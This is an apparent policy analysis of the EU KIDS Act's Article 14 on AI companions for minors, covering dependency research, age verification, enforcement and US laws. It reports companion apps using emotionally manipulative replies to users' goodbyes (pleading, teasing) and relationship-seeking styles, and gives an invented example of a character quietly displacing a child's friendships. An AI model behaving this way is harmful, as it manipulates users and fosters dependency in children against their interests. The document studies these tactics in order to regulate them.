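Not all the duties are expensive. A company that leaves out the bedtime plea, or never builds a notes file, saves itself some work. It may lose income if children then use the app less, but legislators have little reason to protect income that depends on children finding it hard to leave. Evaluation is the main burden. The AI Office or national authorities could reduce it by publishing standard test conversations and simulated users that any developer can run. That would help a team of six more than an exemption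 from monitoring, which would leave the team's users unprotected.

### Who checks the provider's own tests?

As Galissaire describes Article 14, providers would conduct the risk evaluation themselves. They know their product best, and outside testers could not examine every chatbot in Europe. But a company that has spent a year building a character has a strong incentive to conclude that the character is not too attractive. The company would also choose the simulated children, the number of evenings tested and the acceptable error rate.

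The Future of Life Institute makes five recommendations. It wants someone other than the provider to verify the protections, and it asks for clear definitions, rules that authorities can enforce, and a focus on the gravest dangers to children. The institute supports the proposal overall and calls it a sound basis, so its recommendations are meant to tighten Article 14 rather than replace it.

Independent verification would change the most for companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, suggests what the institute has in mind. The bill would require independent safety testing, before release, of conversational AI that minors will foreseeably use, and would impose a duty of care on both developers and operators. For Lena's app, that duty would apply to the company that trained the model as well as the one that built the character,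 so it would cover the agreeable manner that the app company cannot remove by itself.

Independent testing would add to the costs that worry small developers, and it needs testers who know what to look for. The case for it is strongest for the parts of Article 14 with a clear right answer, such as whether the character can recall a pet's name days later or how it replies to a child who mentions suicide. For emotional dependency, outside testers would have no better agreed measure than the company has. A reasonable compromise would be to require outside tests of memory and crisis responses first, starting with the apps that most minors use, and to let companies evaluate dependency themselves if they publish their methods.

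## When does attachment become emotional dependency, and can it be measured?

A child can be attached to an AI companion without depending on it emotionally. She may look forward to the evening chat and feel sad when it ends, as she might feel about time with a grandmother or a dog. She is emotionally dependent if she relies on the companion for emotional support in a way that harms her or displaces her relationships with people. If she stopped answering her friends, or kept going back to the companion even though the chats no longer made her feel better, that would suggest dependency.

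Roeingh considers the boundary between regular use and reliance far from clear. Providers would still have to predict which designs cross it, because Article 14(1)(a) would prohibit simulated relationships "likely to create emotional dependencies".

### What would have to be likely, and for whom?

"Likely" can describe the risk to a particular child or the result across all of an app's users. If a feature makes one child in twenty dependent, any particular child is unlikely to become dependent, but an app with 50,000 users under 18 would end up with about 2,500 dependent children. A company's lawyer would prefer the first reading, and a consumer group the second. The second suits a safety law better, because a car maker can't defend a faulty brake by saying that it works for most drivers. But it needs a threshold, because with enough users, somebody will come to depend on almost any product.

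The answer also depends on which child an authority considers. A 13-year-old with close friends may tire of the character in a week, while one who eats lunch alone may not. EU consumer law has a test for similar cases. If a company can foresee that a practice will affect people who are vulnerable because of their age, courts judge it by its effect on the average member of that group. Under such a test, an authority would compare Lena with other 13-year-olds, not with adults. But the test would still ignore differences in loneliness, and lonely children are presumably more likely to install a companion, so the children who use the product would be a better reference group.

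The phrase also sets no time period. Lena's case took two months to develop, so a one-week test would have missed it. The verb "create" also raises the question of causation, because an app that attracts lonely children will have many lonely users even if it makes none of them lonelier.

Bad intent alone might not be enough to breach Article 14. According to Galissaire, Article 9 covers social media designs "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive use, but the wording of Article 14 that Roeingh quotes includes only "likely". A company whose internal emails discussed how to make children need its character could argue that the plan had failed, though an authority would surely use the emails as evidence that dependency was likely.

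According to Euractiv, von der Leyen put the burden of proof on the platforms at the launch, as her expert panel had advised. But an authority normally has to prove a breach before it can fine a company. The duty to evaluate risks before release would shift part of that work to companies, since a company without a proper evaluation would already have broken a rule.

Shifting the burden of proof to companies achieves little unless someone also sets a standard for the tests. A company could give its app to 40 people for a week, find no statistically significant rise in dependency and call that proof that the app is safe. A trial that small would probably find no significant rise even if the app were quite harmful.

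### A pattern made of harmless messages

Roeingh's main argument is that harm may come from a pattern over weeks or months, in which no single message looks wrong. An invented series of messages from Lena's chats shows how this could happen.

In the first week, Lena writes that nobody sat with her at lunch. The character answers, "That sounds horrible. I'm glad you told me." In the third week she complains that her friend Mia never listens, and the character replies, "You can always talk to me about it." In the fifth week she wonders whether to go to Mia's birthday party. The character writes, "Only if you feel like it. We could finish our story instead." By the eighth week she has stopped mentioning Mia, and the character says how much it enjoys their evenings.

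A kind aunt could have said any of these things, and a filter that checks replies one at a time would be right to pass all four. The problem is partly what the character left out. Over eight weeks, Lena brought up a problem with other children perhaps thirty times, and the character never suggested that she talk to Mia, a parent or a teacher. Leaving out that suggestion is normal in a single reply but would be a reason to worry in thirty in a row.

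So a test for this kind of harm has to count behaviours across conversations, such as how often the character points the child towards other people and how often it offers itself instead. This can be done with stored or simulated chats. Deciding what the counts should be is much harder, because a companion that answered every complaint by suggesting the child talk to their mother would be useless to a child whose mother was the problem.

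### Two four-week trials

The best evidence on whether chatbots cause dependency comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different versions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports one such experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice) and one kind of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice).

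The team measured dependency with questionnaires named in the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The ADS-9, a scale of affective dependence, covers distress at separation and the feeling of needing the other party. The PCUS measures compulsive chatbot use with bad consequences, and the ULS-8 measures loneliness. Separate scales are useful because a person can use a chatbot compulsively without being fond of it, or miss it without being lonely.

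Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the month than those who spent less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The link with time was strongest for dependence. But participants chose how long to talk instead of being randomly assigned an amount of time, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked more.

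The randomised comparisons fit the Commission's theory less well. After controlling for time spent, users of the engaging voice scored slightly lower on dependency than users of plain text, and people assigned to personal conversations scored lower than those who could talk about anything. Expressive design could still contribute to dependency, because the engaging voice kept people talking longest, for 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, and controlling for time removes one of the main ways it could create dependency. The voice's advantage over text also faded among heavy users.

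After the first week, the average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Most participants were far from dependent, so the trial is mainly useful for studying small changes at the low end of the scale.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. To vary the chatbot's warmth, the researchers identified a direction in those numbers that corresponded to seeking a relationship (joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have experiences and showing interest in the user). By adding or subtracting this direction at different strengths, they made five versions of one model, from cold and formal to intensely personal.

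The trial drew on addiction research, which distinguishes liking something from wanting it. The two mostly go together in a healthy friendship, but in dependency a person wants the thing more while enjoying it less.

Something similar happened with the warm versions. In the first session, participants found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions, and this difference grew over the month. Those who had used the warm versions were also keener to seek AI companionship in future, even though their feeling that the AI understood them declined.

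Kirk and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking and wanting of the AI had each gone up or down. They found that 23% wanted the AI more but liked it less, which they describe as signals of dependency forming. However, if the ups and downs had been pure chance, about a quarter of participants would have landed in this group.

The difference between the randomised groups is much better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern. When warmth was combined with emotional conversations, there was one extra person for every 11. If the first result carried over to children, it would mean roughly 2,200 extra cases among the 50,000 minors who use Lena's app. The app would almost certainly produce the pattern in many children, even though any one child would be unlikely to develop it. The two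 readings of "likely" would therefore lead to opposite verdicts on the app.

Attachment was highest with the moderately warm version of the chatbot and lower with the most intense one, which some people apparently found too much. If authorities enforced Article 14 only against theatrical behaviour, such as declarations of love, companies might adopt the milder style, which creates more attachment. Participants noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier chats, but this moved their view of it from tool towards friend by only 3 points, compared with more than 14 for warmth. The default limit on conversational memory may therefore do less to prevent dependency than its place in Article 14 suggests, though it would still protect privacy.

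*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year rather than four weeks. It found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. This is the displacement that worries the Commission, measured over a realistic period. But the study did not randomly assign users to a companion, and only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for the dropouts statistically, which helps only if they correctly modelled who drops out. Of the 439 who answered, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether, so many users evidently can leave.

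Users also grow attached to ordinary assistants. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Ershadi, 2025), an exploratory Microsoft study of general-purpose AI, reports that perceived attachment rose by 33 percentage points among active users. Attachment is not dependency, but the result supports putting companions and ordinary assistants under the same article.

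### How companion apps say goodbye

A goodbye is a convenient moment to test because the user has said she wants to leave, and anyone can see whether the app's reply respects that. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps this way. A language model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a goodbye. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

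| App | Replies to a goodbye that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. It covers behaviour ranging in seriousness from "You're leaving already?" to a character that grabs the user by the arm. About 8% of all goodbyes to those five apps received a reply suggesting that the user's departure would hurt the character, the kind closest to "I'll be lonely without you". At that rate, if Lena said goodbye every evening for two months, she would get such a reply about five times.

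Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, scored zero, which shows that a company can build a companion that lets users leave. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference to the app's purpose, which is plausible, but one app is a small sample. The audit dates from 2025, and the companies may have changed their products since. It also tested short chats with new accounts or fresh conversations, so it could not show how a character behaves after two months.

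To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who got a neutral farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average. When the character pleaded that it existed only for the user and needed them, people stayed 42 seconds. When it teased that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed 98 seconds and sent about fifteen times as many messages as the neutral group.

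These results are awkward for Article 14 because the plea, which plainly simulates a relationship, was the least effective of the five tactics tested. The teaser was the most effective. It worked through curiosity, like a cliffhanger, and a company could argue that this doesn't simulate a relationship. Staying 82 seconds longer is not dependency either. In a sample of the continued conversations that the researchers read, three quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite. The experiment shows that these replies can override an adult's decision to stop on one occasion, but a single session can't show whether hearing them every night makes a child dependent.

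### Companions can also help

By contrast, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of the Flourish app with students, found small improvements in loneliness and sense of belonging compared with students who did not get the app. The effects were only just statistically significant (p = 0.038 and 0.030) and probably too small for most individuals to notice.

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness also fell slightly over the month after accounting for time spent. But all participants used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the drop. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) reviews other research in which one 15-minute chat reduced loneliness, and therapy chatbots eased the symptoms of adults with depression or anxiety compared with people on a waiting list.

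Kirk and colleagues found that mood improved right after each conversation with a warm chatbot, but the improvement shrank over the weeks, and after a month there was no measurable benefit to emotional or social health. Short-term relief can coexist with long-term dependency, because a child who feels better briefly after each conversation has a good reason to return.

Goutbeek argues that a companion's effect depends largely on what it replaces. Lena loses out if an hour with a character replaces an hour with Mia, but she may benefit if she would otherwise have spent that hour scrolling alone. Article 14, as Roeingh describes it, doesn't specify how an authority should weigh a slight benefit for many children against dependency in a few.

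### Why results from adults only go so far

The participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial were 40 years old on average, and nearly half had full-time jobs. The participants in Kirk's trial and De Freitas' experiments were also adults. Lena is 13 and still learning how to settle a quarrel or put up with a boring friend. If a companion takes the place of that practice, she may not learn something that a married 40-year-old already knows. She also has less control over her bedtime. These are good reasons to expect stronger effects in children, but the studies didn't test this. The effects could also be weaker, since children might get bored sooner.

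The amount of use also differed. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Goutbeek cites 93 minutes a day for the average Character.AI user, more than seventeen times the trial's average. The trial's results are therefore weak evidence that use at that level is safe.

The adult trials show that a warmer design can increase attachment when everything else is equal, which is the mechanism Article 14 assumes. But neither these trials nor the French survey of children and parents can provide the numbers for a threshold for minors.

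Better trials with minors would be difficult to run. Researchers can hardly assign lonely 12-year-olds to use a product they suspect is harmful. Goutbeek adds that studying these harms in a clinical setting would legally make the chatbot a medical device, subject to all the requirements for one.

### Warmth that comes from training

A chatbot can become warm and agreeable without anyone adding a companion feature. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually train it further on people's judgments. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to score replies by how likely raters are to prefer them, then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. If raters tend to prefer "That sounds really hard, I'm here for you" to "Try talking to her tomorrow", the chatbot learns the first style.

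Training can turn raters' slight preference for warm replies into a strong tendency for the chatbot to give them. The standard method scores replies so that the odds of raters choosing one over another are e^(difference in scores). If 60% of raters prefer a warm reply to a plain one, the odds are 1.5 and the difference in scores is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving the warm reply by e^(0.41/β), where β is a setting that limits how far the chatbot may move from its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 58. If training fully succeeded, a chatbot that used to give each reply half the time would give the warm one 98% of the time.

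Raters also tend to judge single exchanges. In Kirk's trial, the warm versions had their largest lead in the first session and had lost most of it by the twentieth. Training on first impressions therefore overestimates how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run.

General assistants have become more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues had a language model rate 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10, using the same 100 prompts for each. The scores rose by nearly one point a year. The typical 2025 model was more than halfway from the trial's neutral version to the moderately warm version, which people became most attached to. McStay argues in Tech Policy Press that flattery and human-like behaviour cause emotional dependency, and that general assistants have both.

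A company like OpenAI trains its own chatbot and would be responsible for its behaviour whatever the cause, so Roeingh's objection that Article 14 does not expressly address training hardly matters in its case. A rule about training methods might even be worse than one about behaviour, because the methods change quickly and an authority can observe a chatbot's replies much more easily than a training run.

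The objection is stronger for the company behind Lena's app, which rents its model and would be liable for a conversational manner it did not choose. Kirk's technique could partly solve this problem, because it made a model more reserved without retraining, and users gradually warmed to the reserved versions. But it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies have with open models, such as the Llama model in the trial, but usually not with rented ones.

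Continued training is another weak point. If a company keeps adjusting its model to keep children chatting, each update can bring back behaviour the company removed after the last evaluation. Legislators could address both problems without regulating training in general. They could require developers to give their business customers test results on relationship-seeking, and bar companies from using the time minors spend in the app as a training signal.

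### What could count as proof?

Before release, a company can measure quite precisely what its chatbot does. The goodbye audit is cheap, and an authority could repeat it from outside, but it needs enough tests. If a companion goes through 200 goodbyes without a plea, as Flourish did, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Lena would have less than a 10% chance of hearing a plea in two months if the rate were below 1 in 570. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a company would need about 1,700 goodbyes in a row without a plea, which is feasible with simulated users.

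Automated scoring of the kind Kirk and colleagues used could show whether a new version of a companion is warmer than the last. Another model assigns the warmth scores, so a company should check a sample against human judgments. Neither kind of test measures the effect on the child.

A company could measure a companion's effects before release by comparing it with a plainer version of the same product in a trial with adults. Suppose a fifth of users would show Kirk's pattern of wanting more and liking less even with the plainer version, and the companion causes it in one more person in every 23. A trial would need about 3,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI and MIT paid each participant $100, and at that rate the payments alone would come to $300,000. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a company with 80 employees might not. Small companies could share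 the cost, or test only for changes in sadness at parting, which a smaller trial might detect.

Only monitoring after release can show whether children see less of their friends over a school year, or whether they can stop when they want to. Usage data alone won't show whether the companion is the cause, because heavy use may be a symptom of loneliness as well as a cause of it. A company could learn much more by removing a suspect feature, such as the "friendship level", for a random half of its young users and comparing the two groups after three months. This avoids the main ethical problem with trials on minors, since nobody gets a riskier product than before.

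Outside researchers could also study real conversations with users' consent. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 of 1,131 adult Character.AI users shared their chat histories for an extra $20. This yielded 464,687 messages, enough to look for patterns across weeks. But four in five users did not contribute, and those who did may have had less to hide. To study children's chats, researchers would also need a parent's consent, and a teenager who knows this may well decline.

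Goutbeek proposes independent assessment modelled on Euro NCAP, the programme that crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. Crash tests can assess a car before anyone is injured in it because engineers measure the forces on a dummy, and earlier research has established which forces break bones. Tests of AI companions' behaviour also exist, but research has only begun to establish which behaviours lead to dependency, and mostly in adults.

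An authority could still start with behaviours that testers can already measure, such as pleading with a child to stay or discouraging her from seeing friends, and treat them as likely to create dependency unless the provider shows otherwise. Any threshold for general warmth would be arbitrary today, so the authority could instead require providers to compare the companion with a plainer version and supply follow-up data from real users. A provider that ran the comparison honestly and acted on the result would have a reasonable defence, even if some of its users later became dependent.

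## Who would check ages and enforce the rules?

If Lena typed a false birth year when she installed her companion app, the company would still have to give her a character that doesn't plead with her at bedtime. The design duties would apply until age assurance established that she was over 18, and a typed date is weak evidence of that. The company could not defend itself by saying it thought she was an adult.

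### What adults would notice

An adult who did not prove his age would get the minor's version. Someone who uses ChatGPT to repair spreadsheets would have the nuisance of explaining the spreadsheet again in every new chat. For a widower who has talked to the same companion for three years, the change could be almost like losing the character.

Social networks would face a stricter rule. They would have six months to check existing accounts and, according to Dreyer, would then have to deactivate every account whose holder's age they could not establish. They could skip the check if they were highly certain that the holder was over 15, for instance because of the account's opening date or a stored credit card.

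Account creation dates would be much less useful for checking chatbot users' ages, even if legislators allowed them as evidence. The age threshold is 18 rather than 15, and ChatGPT opened in November 2022, so no ChatGPT account is old enough to prove by itself that its holder is 18.

A provider could avoid most age checks by giving everyone the minor's version, and a small company with a study assistant might well do that. But parents would have to enable access for children under 13. If that duty also applied by default, an adult who refused the check would need a parent's permission, which nobody can have intended. Providers would probably need a second check at 13, which is harder because many 12-year-olds have no identity document of their own.

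### Verification or estimation?

Age verification relies on proof, such as a passport or bank records, while age estimation infers age from a person's face, voice or behaviour. Galissaire explains that Chapter V sets out when providers must use verification and when estimation is enough. Burt (2026) reported in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* that the checks would extend to AI services, with the EU's planned digital identity wallets as the long-term means of verification.

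Which method of checking age AI companions would need is still unclear. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the DSA recommend age verification for pornography and gambling, and accept estimation for some lesser risks. Estimation might therefore be enough for AI companions, since children could lawfully use them. But the check would also determine whether a provider could remove the protections, which is a good reason to require verification before unlocking a romantic character.

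Age estimation lets far fewer minors through if it includes a safety margin. Suppose the errors of a face-scanning program follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. If a company accepted everyone who looked 18, about 37% of people who had just turned 17 would pass as adults. If it accepted only those who looked 25, about 0.4% of them would. The margin mostly burdens young adults. About 98% of people who had just turned 19 would fail and need a document, but hardly anyone aged 45 would.

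A chatbot's provider can also estimate age from conversations, and OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. Users don't have to show documents, but software has to analyse how they use the chatbot, which for a companion may be more intrusive than a well-designed document check.

### How the EU's app proves an age

The Commission has developed its own age-verification app. Von der Leyen compared it to shops that ask for proof of age from people buying alcohol, as Euronews (2026) reported in April. The technical blueprint that the Commission published in July 2025 works roughly like this for a 45-year-old called Karl:

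1. Karl installs the app and proves his age once to an issuer, for example with his electronic identity card or through his bank.
2. The issuer sends his phone a batch of digitally signed certificates. Each certificate states that the holder is over 18, without his name or date of birth.
3. Karl opens a companion app, which asks his phone for proof that he is over 18, and he approves the request.
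4. The phone hands over one certificate. It also uses a secret key to show that the issuer made the certificate for this phone, so a copy would be useless elsewhere.
5. The companion app checks the issuer's signature against a list of trusted issuers. It learns that Karl is over 18 and nothing else about him.
6. The phone discards the certificate, so two companies cannot compare certificates and discover that they share a customer.

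The issuer does not take part in steps 3 to 6, so it does not learn which app Karl opened. But it knows whose phone received each certificate, so the issuer and the companion company could identify him by comparing their records. A zero-knowledge proof would prevent this by letting the phone prove mathematically that it holds a valid certificate without handing the certificate over. The 2025 blueprint treated these proofs as a later addition.

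The app also can't verify who is holding the phone. Lena could pass the check by borrowing her mother's phone for a minute, and her account might then count as an adult's for years unless the company repeats the check.

### The privacy objections

Schmon (2026), writing for the American digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objects in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the Act would put online services behind age gates, expand intrusive age verification and undermine the privacy of all users. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, also warned on launch day that age checks make privacy trade-offs unavoidable. Its warning should be treated with some caution because its members would have to pay for the checks, but the Foundation has no such interest and makes much the same point.

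Von der Leyen's comparison with a shop is a partial reply. The app would give a company less information than Karl gives a cashier, who sees the name and photo on his ID card. But many chatbot companies would ask a 45-year-old for proof of age, which a cashier rarely does.

The app answers the objection only for people who use it. If Chapter V lets providers choose other methods of similar reliability, some companies will ask users for a photo of their passport. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers who broke into a contractor's system might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of those users had sent in the photos to settle a dispute about their age. Legislators could reduce this risk considerably by requiring every provider to accept the EU app and forbidding companies to keep documents after a check.

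The objection is weaker for AI companions in one respect, because an adult who refuses the check still has a usable chatbot. But the conversations are unusually intimate, the app does not hide the email address or payment card that Karl has already given the company, and anonymous users have the most to lose.

*How can the EU protect children online while dismantling the very rules*, published before the proposal by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, argues more broadly that EU policy increasingly favours restrictive technical measures while weakening core safeguards. Article 14 is a fair answer to part of this criticism because it regulates the product itself, but the age check still determines who gets the safer product.

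### Two groups of supervisors

Article 34 creates no new authority. Under Article 34(1), the DSA's enforcers would supervise social networks, video-sharing and gaming platforms, and app stores. Each country has a Digital Services Coordinator for this work, and the Commission supervises very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU).

Article 34(2) would place AI companions and general conversational chatbots under the AI Act's system. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, would handle much of the enforcement, alongside the Commission's AI Office. Galissaire adds that member states would name further authorities for video games outside the DSA. One authority could therefore supervise a downloaded game while another supervises what a talking character in it says.

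How the AI Office and national authorities would divide enforcement depends on the revision of the AI Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). The revision gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission originally proposed that the office supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large platforms. If the same division applied to the KIDS Act, the AI Office would supervise ChatGPT, while national authorities would supervise Lena's app, which rents its model.

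That would leave some of the smallest and least careful companies to national authorities, many of which are new to this work. The AI Office is also stretched. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained powers in August to demand access to the most advanced AI models. Staff who test models for dangerous capabilities may not know much about lonely young teenagers.

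Product supervision suits companions in one way, since it would let a market surveillance authority test a chatbot's behaviour and order its maker to change the chatbot or take it off the market. But the DSA's enforcers have far more experience of child-protection cases.

The two groups would also apply different kinds of rules. A Commission official expected a list of dos and don'ts to speed up DSA enforcement (Brandstätter, 2026, *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don’ts list, EU official says*). Article 9 comes close to such a list, since an authority can see whether a video plays automatically. Article 14's phrase "likely to create emotional dependencies" is harder to check, so cases about companions will probably take longer.

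### How high could the fines be?

*Meta, OpenAI face crackdown under new EU Kids Act* (2026), written on launch day by the AI news editor of the Dutch technology site IO+, put the maximum fine at 6% of revenue. That is also the maximum under the DSA, so the figure is plausible for social networks, but it is weak evidence for AI companions, which would come under a different system.

The AI Act's two main maximum fines are €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. These maximums cover only breaches listed in the AI Act, which do not include breaches of Article 14 of the KIDS Act. The KIDS Act would therefore have to set its own maximum or specify which existing one applies. A 6% maximum for companions would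 need to be confirmed in the KIDS Act's penalty provisions.

If the company behind Lena's app had a turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine would be €600,000 under the 6% ceiling and €300,000 under the 3% ceiling. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the figures would be €600 million and €300 million. If the lower ceiling applied to companions, a social network could be fined twice as large a share of its turnover for an autoplay button as a companion company could for a character that begs a child to stay.

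Collecting a fine from a company with no office in the EU is another problem. The DSA requires foreign providers to appoint a legal representative in the EU, but the AI Act requires this only for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and Lena's app is neither. Unless the KIDS Act adds such a duty, an authority's best option may be to get app stores to stop offering the app in Europe.

### The Digital Fairness Act

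Since the KIDS Act appeared, the Commission has proposed the Digital Fairness Act, the EU's planned overhaul of consumer law. It did so on 11 November 2026 as COM(2026) 1100, and Parliament and Council have yet to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The act's rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

The proposal would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA has a similar ban, but only for online platforms, so the new one could cover a standalone companion app. Whether a character's reply counts as part of an "interface" is debatable, though a button labelled "Leave Milo all alone" surely would.

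Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that consumers could switch off addictive features that encourage excessive spending. This would not help much with a free app that takes up a child's evenings without selling anything. The Commission could investigate large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

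Under the KIDS Act, Lena counts as a minor until the company shows otherwise. But the Digital Fairness Act limits targeted advertising and personalised prices for minors only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that traders need not process extra data to find out. A companion company that never checked Lena's age could therefore have to turn off the character's memory for her and still claim that it may target her with advertisements. Legislators could fix this by adding the KIDS Act's presumption to the Digital Fairness Act.

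### One companion inside a social network

Suppose a social network with 60 million users in the EU builds a companion called Milo into its app. Lena, who is 13, has a mini account. At 11 one night, her phone shows a notification: "I keep thinking about your quarrel with Mia. Come back and talk?" When she opens it, Milo suggests she buy him a virtual rose. The table assumes legislators adopt both proposals in their present form.

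| Law | Question about Milo | Who could act | Highest fine for a large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Did the network assess and reduce the risks Milo creates for minors? | Commission | 6% of turnover |
| AI Act | Does Milo exploit Lena's age, and does she know he is an AI? | AI Office or national AI authority | 7% for exploitation, 3% for a missing notice |
| KIDS Act, Article 9 | Does the notification draw a minor back to the network? | Commission, as DSA enforcer | Probably 6% |
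| KIDS Act, Article 14 | Does Milo simulate a relationship, and may he remember the quarrel? | AI Office or national AI authority | Unconfirmed |
| GDPR | Does the network have a legal basis for using what Lena told Milo? | Data protection authority | 4%, or €20 million if higher |
| Digital Fairness Act | Does the app manipulate Lena into buying the rose? | National consumer authority or Commission | 6% if the Commission acts |

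The notification alone could fall under both articles of the KIDS Act, which have different supervisors. The DSA team would look at when and why the message was sent, and the AI team would look at its wording and at Milo's memory. If each team waited for the other to act, Lena would keep getting the notifications.

The Digital Fairness Act would require companies to turn off virtual currencies for minors by default if their product is aimed at minors or they know that minors use it. If Lena needed such a currency to pay for the rose, a parent would have to approve it first.

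It is less clear who would enforce the rule against displaying embedded companions prominently. It might be the DSA team, because the rule protects users of a social network, or the AI team, because it concerns an AI companion. A company that runs both the network and the companion can't shift responsibility to a partner. If the network had rented Milo from a start-up, the two teams might start by investigating different companies.

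### Would Article 34(7) settle conflicts?

Galissaire notes that the same product or feature could fall under several of these laws, and that the Commission acknowledges this in Article 34(7). Under that provision, the Commission, the member states and the national authorities are to coordinate their work, which could stop two teams from demanding the same documents. But the duty to coordinate does not determine which authority leads a case or whose view prevails when they disagree.

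Coordination also affects whether a second fine is lawful. EU law generally forbids punishing a company twice for the same offence. In a 2022 case about the Belgian postal company bpost, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that two authorities could pursue the same conduct under different laws if clear rules made this foreseeable, the authorities coordinated their proceedings and kept them close together in time, and the total penalty was proportionate. If the DSA and AI teams each fined the network over Lena's notification without talking to each other, its lawyers would have a good argument against the second fine.

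Contradictory orders would be harder to deal with. After Lena mentions suicidal thoughts, an AI authority might want the network to keep a safety note for three months, while a data protection authority might order it to delete the note after a week. The AI authority could not overrule that order, because the EU treaties guarantee data protection authorities' independence. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court held that the competition authority had to consult the data protection authorities and could not depart from their decisions on the same conduct. If judges applied that reasoning here, the one-week limit would stand unless a court overturned it. Legislators could avoid the dispute by writing a storage period for safety notes into Article 14.

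## How do American laws treat the same products?

California has already passed a law with a storage period of this kind. If a chatbot company alerts a parent that a child is at imminent risk of suicide, it will have to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 10 September 2026, a week before the Commission presented the EU KIDS Act. New York followed in October, and a bill in the US Senate would bar minors from AI companions.

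### New York lists forbidden features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, S9051B, on 28 October. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a careful blog post on the text, mentions a news report that gave 1 June instead and an approval memo that might change the date.

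The law applies to any "covered AI companion", meaning a generative AI system with a natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". This definition does not require any particular purpose, personality or emotion, so on a plain reading it covers ChatGPT as well as Replika, though no court or regulator has yet confirmed this. New York's earlier companion law, in force since November 2025, is narrower. Its definition refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and start conversations unprompted, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains.

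The three exemptions cover customer service and product information; tools for efficiency, research or technical help; and systems that businesses use internally. The first two apply only if the chatbot can't respond on other subjects, so a wine shop's chatbot that would also discuss a user's divorce would not be exempt. A company's internal AI assistant that an intern uses would still be exempt.

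Companies may not offer minors any of twelve "unsafe" features. A chatbot may not suggest to them that it is human, is alive or has human emotions, or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with them. The list also covers flattery, emotional appeals, statements framed as the chatbot's own opinions, and unprompted questions about the user's feelings. Other entries cover encouraging secrecy or isolation, promoting suicide, disordered eating or drug abuse, and sexually explicit material. The state's attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship.

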